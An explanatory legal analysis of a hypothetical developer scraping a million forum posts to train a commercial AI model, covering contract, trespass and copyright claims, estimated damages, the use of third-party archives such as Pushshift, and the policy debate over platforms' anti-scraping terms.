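A hypothetical developer in California sends bots to a discussion platform and copies a million public posts to train a commercial model. The developer has no account and never logs in. The platform's terms resemble Reddit's and are linked at the bottom of each page. Users own their posts, and the platform has only a non-exclusive licence.

| Claim | Who can sue | What could defeat it | What a winner could recover |
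|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The platform | No notice of the terms; preemption; no provable loss | Delivery costs, possibly a licence fee, and an order to stop |
| Trespass to chattels | The platform | No real harm to the servers | The cost of that harm, an order to stop, and punitive damages in a bad enough case |
| Copyright infringement | Each author | No registration; fair use; too little originality | Actual losses and related profits, or statutory damages if the author registered in time |

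On these facts the contract claim probably fails, because nothing shows that the developer knew the terms. If the platform sends a clear warning halfway through and the developer keeps scraping, the platform has a decent claim for the remaining 500,000 posts but still a poor one for those already taken.

The sums are small, even for the full million posts. If each page is half a megabyte and delivery costs five cents a gigabyte, the platform spent $25. Reddit has charged third-party apps 24 cents per thousand requests since 2023, which would come to $240 at one post per request. Reddit reported over a billion posts and 16 billion comments in its prospectus, so a proportionate share of Google's reported $60 million a year is about $3,500. At X's rate, the sum is $15,000. All of these sums are far below the cost of a lawsuit, and each side normally pays its own lawyers unless the terms provide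 otherwise.

A trespass claim adds little unless the scraping strains the platform's servers. A bot requesting one page a second would take about twelve days to fetch a million pages and would barely affect a large platform. The claim becomes serious when a scraper concentrates its requests on a few servers, as X Corp. alleged, or collects billions of pages.

Recovery for infringement depends almost entirely on registration. An author who had not registered in time would have to pay to register and could then claim about a third of a cent per post at Google's price. If every post were original and every author had registered in time, the minimum award would be $750 million, but the developer would then have a strong reason to argue fair use and a good argument under *Bartz*. Almost no one registers forum posts, so a platform with a modest contract claim can still be the most dangerous plaintiff.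 Only the platform has both a reason to sue and the money to do it, and an injunction could cost the developer far more than the damages.

### The same posts from someone else's dataset

The developer might instead download the million posts from an archive that a researcher compiled years ago and put online. The Pushshift archive, for example, gave researchers billions of Reddit comments before Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in 2023.

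The developer never visited the platform, so it did not accept the platform's terms or access its servers. Reddit itself distinguishes its terms from copyright on the ground that the terms bind only those who accept them, quoting the Ninth Circuit's statement in *MDY* that "strangers may do as they please".

The platform could sue the researcher, who may have broken the terms but is unlikely to have much money. If the developer had hired the researcher to do the scraping, a court could treat the scraping as the developer's own, or hold the developer liable for interfering with the researcher's contract with the platform. A developer that downloads a finished archive is in a different position, because the researcher's breach was already over.

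A developer might also have accepted the platform's terms for an unrelated reason, such as buying advertisements. The platform could then argue that the terms' ban on commercial exploitation covers copies from any source. Judge Chen's narrow reading of Meta's terms in Meta v. Bright Data weakens that argument. The preemption defense would also be strongest here, because the platform could not point to any visit to its site and would be objecting only to the use of text.

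Copyright still applies because downloading the archive makes new copies. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* describes how Ross got its Westlaw material through a contractor after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Ross still faced an infringement claim. A developer that honestly believed the archive was lawful would still be liable if its use was not fair, although a court could reduce statutory damages to $200 a work.

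Developers therefore have a reason to get their data through intermediaries when platforms rely on contract claims. If someone bypassed a technical barrier, the platform can bring access-control claims, as Reddit did against SerpApi. Otherwise, it has to pursue whoever made the first copy. The arrangement also doesn't help people who deleted their posts, because the archive keeps the old versions.

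### The argument over enforcing anti-scraping terms

The argument for letting platforms sue is that authors cannot protect themselves. Somebody who writes about an addiction under a pseudonym will not register the post, watch for crawlers or hire a lawyer. Reddit can do those things for all its users at once. In its complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), Reddit accuses Anthropic of training on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent". MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot* quotes Reddit's claim that licensing lets it impose "meaningful guardrails" on what buyers do. The best example of these guardrails is deletion notices, because an author acting alone has no comparable way to reach every company that holds a copy.

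The load that scrapers put on servers is a separate and equally legitimate concern. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bandwidth for downloading its images and videos had grown by half since January 2024, largely because of bots. Wikimedia lets people copy its content under free licences and still finds scrapers costly, which suggests that Reddit's complaint about its servers is more than an excuse to charge for text. Platforms that cannot enforce limits on bots may also put everything behind a login, which would leave ordinary readers with access to less.

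Critics reply that the platforms are claiming control over other people's speech. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt about Reddit's suit over Google results, accepts that the burden of scraping is a fair worry but thinks technical measures can often deal with abuse. In his view, Reddit just wants AI companies to pay. Reddit objects that Anthropic never sought consent, but Reddit relied on the broad permission in its terms to license posts to Google and did not ask each author, so the objection partly applies to its own business.

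The critics' concern also extends beyond AI companies. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used a scraping tool to gather posts for reports on hateful content, and blamed it for millions in lost advertising. Courthouse News reports that a judge dismissed the case on free speech grounds in March 2024. A platform that can forbid all unapproved collection could block people who want to study it. Licence fees can also exclude researchers, though less directly, because a university laboratory cannot afford the $60 million that Google can.

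The two sides disagree most about who should decide whether a post can be used when its author hasn't said. Platforms assume the author would want protection, which is probably right for a post about an illness. This is much less obvious for a software fix or a recipe, since many people post those so that others will use them. Terms that require deletion and limit the load from bots serve both kinds of author, while a general ban that the platform lifts for whoever pays mainly serves the platform.

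A court could reflect that difference in the remedy. It could order a scraper to stop, to pay for the load on the platform's servers and to remove posts that users have deleted, but refuse to award the price of a training licence. The objection is that this would be a weak deterrent. A developer that owes $25 for a million posts has little reason to follow the platform's terms, so the platform would depend on getting an injunction before the bots had finished scraping.
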